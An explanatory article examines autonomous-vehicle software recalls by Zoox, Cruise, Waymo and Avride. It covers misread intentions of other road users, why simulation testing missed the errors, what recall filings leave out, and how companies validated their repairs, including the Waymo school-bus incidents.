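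An unoccupied Zoox robotaxi hit a car coming out of a driveway in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025, but nobody was hurt. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Amazon's Zoox recalls robotaxi for software update after Las Vegas crash*, Zoox explains that the robotaxi predicted the car would keep going, so it slowed down and steered right. The car stopped instead, and the robotaxi braked hard but didn't stop in time. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), which covers 270 vehicles, attributes the crash to an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the other vehicle would enter the robotaxi's lane.

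Zoox said in its statement that the other car was "quickly approaching" the robotaxi's lane, but its filing describes vehicles that edge out of a driveway and then stop. This may be partly because the filing covers a class of situations rather than one crash. The difference still matters for reproducing the error, because a fast approach is much better evidence that a driver will pull out than a slow creep.

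Zoox also doesn't publish the probability that its system gave to the car pulling out. If the system gave 99%, and 99 in 100 drivers in that position do pull out, the prediction was well calibrated even though this driver didn't. The word "inaccurately" suggests that Zoox found the confidence too high, but one crash isn't enough to establish that.

Both systems predicted a manoeuvre that never happened. On a motorway, a false alarm about a lorry usually causes only some unnecessary braking, but in these two cases the response contributed to the crash. Cruise's car stopped where the oncoming car could hit it, and the Zoox robotaxi steered towards a gap that it predicted the other car would leave. A planner that had also allowed for the prediction being wrong might have found a safer response, such as braking earlier in its own lane.

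### Why did testing miss the 40 mph condition?

Within two days of the crash, Zoox confirmed through simulation and analysis that the problem occurred only above 40 mph. The affected software had been on public roads since August 2024. Zoox's filing doesn't explain why the company hadn't found the error through simulation in the previous eight months.

The simplest explanation is that Zoox now knew which situation to test. With a recording of the crash, an engineer can replay it at 30, 35, 40 and 45 mph and see at what speed collisions begin. Before the crash, someone would have had to think of a car that edges out of a driveway, continues long enough to look committed, and then stops while the robotaxi is travelling fast. Testing five values each for the robotaxi's speed, the other car's speed, its starting distance, its stopping point and the moment it stops would take 3,125 combinations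 for a single driveway. Cars that pull out also seem more dangerous than cars that stop, so a team could easily spend most of its tests on them.

The prediction may also have been wrong at lower speeds without anyone noticing. Braking at 6 m/s², a car needs 15 metres to stop from 30 mph and 34 metres from 45 mph. A robotaxi that mispredicted the creeping car at 30 mph might still have had room to brake, and a test that counted only collisions would have recorded a pass. Zoox's description fits either an error that occurs only above 40 mph or one that also occurs at lower speeds but makes a crash unavoidable only above 40 mph. The remedy depends on which it was, because an error that exists at every speed could still cause a crash at 35 mph on a wet road. Measuring the prediction as well as the outcome in each simulated run would show which kind of error it was.

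### A towed pickup and a bendy bus

On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a tow truck was driving along the central turning lane, pulling a pickup backwards. The pickup's front wheels were trailing and turned to one side, so it stuck out into the next lane at a constant angle. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), a Waymo car coming up from behind in that lane wrongly predicted the pickup's movement and hit it. The tow truck didn't stop, and a few minutes later another Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both impacts were at low relative speeds, and neither Waymo car was carrying passengers.

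Waymo calls such an arrangement exceptionally rare, which helps explain why testing missed it. A pickup normally travels roughly in the direction it points, and a towed vehicle normally follows the one in front. The towed pickup did neither, and Waymo doesn't reveal which of these patterns, if either, its system had relied on. A plausibility check based on how vehicles normally steer might even have rejected the correct forecast.

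The second crash shows how a fleet can repeat an error. Two human drivers might have judged the pickup differently, but two cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same situation. Waymo recalled 444 vehicles, any of which could have made the same error. Because both crashes involved the same pickup on the same trip, they provide little more evidence than a single crash would about how common the error was.

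Cruise's crash with an articulated bus, on 23 March 2023 in San Francisco, needed a particular sequence, which Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) sets out:

1. The bus pulled out of a stop ahead of the Cruise car, which could see both its front and rear sections.
2. As the bus straightened up in the lane, the rear section hid the front one.
3. Within a few seconds, the bus began to slow down.
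4. The system assumed that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear would go with it, so the car braked too late.

Suppose the bus slowed at 2 m/s² while the system assumed a constant speed. The predicted position of the bus would be one metre too far forward after one second, four metres after two and nine after three. An error like that could keep a car directly behind the bus from stopping in time.

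The car's sensors detected the back of the bus slowing down throughout, so the software had the data it needed, but it gave more weight to a prediction about the part the sensors couldn't detect. Cruise traced the fault to a release of 12 January, ten weeks before the crash, and the fault was still present in a later release. Any checks Cruise made on those releases either didn't include this sequence or didn't count the result as a failure. Articulated buses are common in San Francisco traffic, unlike pickups towed backwards, so a test library drawn from the city's streets could reasonably have included one braking after it left a stop.

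The turning car and the car in the driveway are the clearer examples of misread driver intent. The pickup and the bus don't strictly qualify, because nobody was steering the pickup, and Cruise's system misjudged how the bus's two joined sections move rather than what its driver wanted.

### Avride's lane changes

Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) describes the August 2026 recall of software in 223 test vehicles, each with an operator on board who could take over. The software could steer into the next lane, merge or swerve without leaving enough room for a vehicle already there, sometimes too suddenly for the operator to react. The stated cause is that the system could carry out inaccurate sideways manoeuvres "with high confidence".

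Avride's wording resembles Zoox's, but the confidence it describes concerns the car's own manoeuvre. Avride doesn't mention wrongly predicting what another driver would do. A car could cut in too close in front of another driver because it expected them to slow down, because it misjudged the gap, or because its planner gave too little weight to the risk, and the filing doesn't show which of these was the cause.

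Avride's remedy was to restrict what the car may do. Three releases between January and March 2026 limited sideways manoeuvres, enforced restrictions on which lane it may enter, and blocked lane changes when the system detected a possible conflict. Such limits can prevent a crash even if the original misjudgement remains, but only when the system detects the conflict. A later release adds a collision warning for the operator, in case the behaviour returns.

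The order of events weakens the evidence that these updates worked. In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into 21 incidents that Avride had reported between December and April. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* lists 16 crashes identified by the agency, one with a minor injury. Avride's safety team did not identify the problem until August, after reviewing the incidents alongside near misses and operator takeovers. It then concluded that the earlier updates had already solved the problem. The updates reached the fleet while the incidents were still occurring, so a count of sideways conflicts before and after each release would have helped show whether the updates worked, but Avride's filing does not include one.

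### What the filings leave out

None of these companies discloses whether its predictor was a neural network, a set of rules or a mixture, so the recalls can't show whether black-box models fail more often than readable ones. The error with the bus could equally have come from a written rule that a hidden front section keeps moving, which an engineer might have read and questioned, or from a network that had learned to behave as if it followed that rule.

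The recall form has a space for the cause of the defect. Cruise left it blank both times, and so did Waymo for the towed pickup. Zoox wrote little more than a shorter description of the defect. Outsiders therefore learn in which situation the prediction failed, but not whether the developer lacked training examples, chose a poor loss function or gave the predictor bad tracking data.

Recalls don't provide a failure rate either. The 444 Waymo vehicles and 270 Zoox vehicles recalled are all those that ran the affected software, whether or not they ever met the situation. Cruise's 2022 filing is unusual because it includes the number of attempts, with one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns across traffic. Allowing for chance, Cruise could be 95% confident only that the rate was below about 1 in 26,000. Nearly all of those turns would have been ordinary. If only 100 of them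 involved a speeding car in the turning lane, the system's record in that situation would be one incident in 100.

### How the companies tested their repairs

| Crash | Time until the first cars had new software | What the company disclosed about testing |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise, left turn | 33 days | The new software would have chosen a path that avoided the crash |
| Cruise, articulated bus | 2 days | The error would not recur |
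| Waymo, towed pickup | 9 days | Rigorous testing and validation, without details |
| Zoox, driveway | 8 days | Simulation, test cars with drivers, then an internal safety clearance |

Cruise and Zoox also kept their cars out of similar situations while they worked on the repair. Cruise disabled left turns across traffic and shrank its service area. Zoox stopped all driverless driving and resumed two days later only where speed limits kept its robotaxis below 40 mph. This was a sensible precaution, but it depended on the speed condition being right, and Zoox had not yet confirmed the root cause.

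Zoox gives the fullest account of its testing, but it doesn't report how many variants of the driveway scene it simulated, whether it set some aside while designing the repair, or whether the new software reacts more slowly to cars that actually pull out. When Zoox recalled its software again three weeks later because of a fault in detecting people lying beside a stopped vehicle, it took 13 days and tested on robotaxis as well as converted cars, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025).

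Cruise's two-day repair is the hardest to judge. The Drive's *cruise recalls all of its autonomous cars after bus crash* describes an update, validated within those two days, that helped the cars recognise articulated vehicles. Two days is enough to replay one crash and many simulated variants of it, but it leaves little time to find out what else the change affected. The original fault was also introduced by an update.

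Driving on the road can't quickly show that such a rare error has been fixed. To be 95% confident that the left-turn error had become rarer than one in 123,560, Cruise would have needed about 370,000 further turns without a repeat. The lack of a second crash in the following months would have been very weak evidence that the repair had worked.

### When a repair meets the same situation every day

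When a situation is more common, a company can find out sooner whether a fix has worked. In 2025 Zoox counted 62 times that its vehicles crossed a lane line unnecessarily near a junction. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) lists several causes, including mislabelled double-parked vehicles and unexpected changes of route. An update in November addressed only some of the crossings. Zoox discovered this by continuing to monitor its fleet, and it released another update in December.

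American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In the best-documented example of a missed error, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for school buses, then drove on too early. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a release of 20 August 2025 that changed how the system predicts what other road users intend. An older feature was designed to keep the car from holding up buses. After the change, the system sometimes classified the car as being in a school bus's way and moved it to clear the road. A new predictor can therefore cause errors through a feature that worked acceptably with the old one. Waymo says its remedy was to prioritize staying stopped over clearing the road.

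All 3,067 vehicles had the update by 17 November 2025. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after that date, so on 6 November 2026 it opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy worked. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA hasn't attributed the later incidents to intent prediction.

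The repair may have helped even though most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the repair, and the period afterwards could be much longer. With invented numbers, 10 incidents in those two months and 15 in the next ten would put 60% after the repair, although the monthly rate had fallen by 70%. Outsiders can't do this calculation with the real figures because NHTSA has kept the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Waymo says in the same article that it has improved its cars' behaviour and received no citations since March.

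The incidents came to light partly because the Austin school district's buses carry cameras that film passing cars. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January 2026. Waymo had tested its software around the district's buses only the month before. No outside body keeps a similar count of creeping cars or badly towed pickups.

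Updating the predictor would not have removed the cause of one of the later incidents. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by US accident investigators, describes a Waymo car that stopped correctly for a bus in Austin on 12 January. The car then queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. If many of the later incidents happened this way, the November update may have fixed the fault it was written for, and Waymo would need to change how its remote staff check what the car has already detected.
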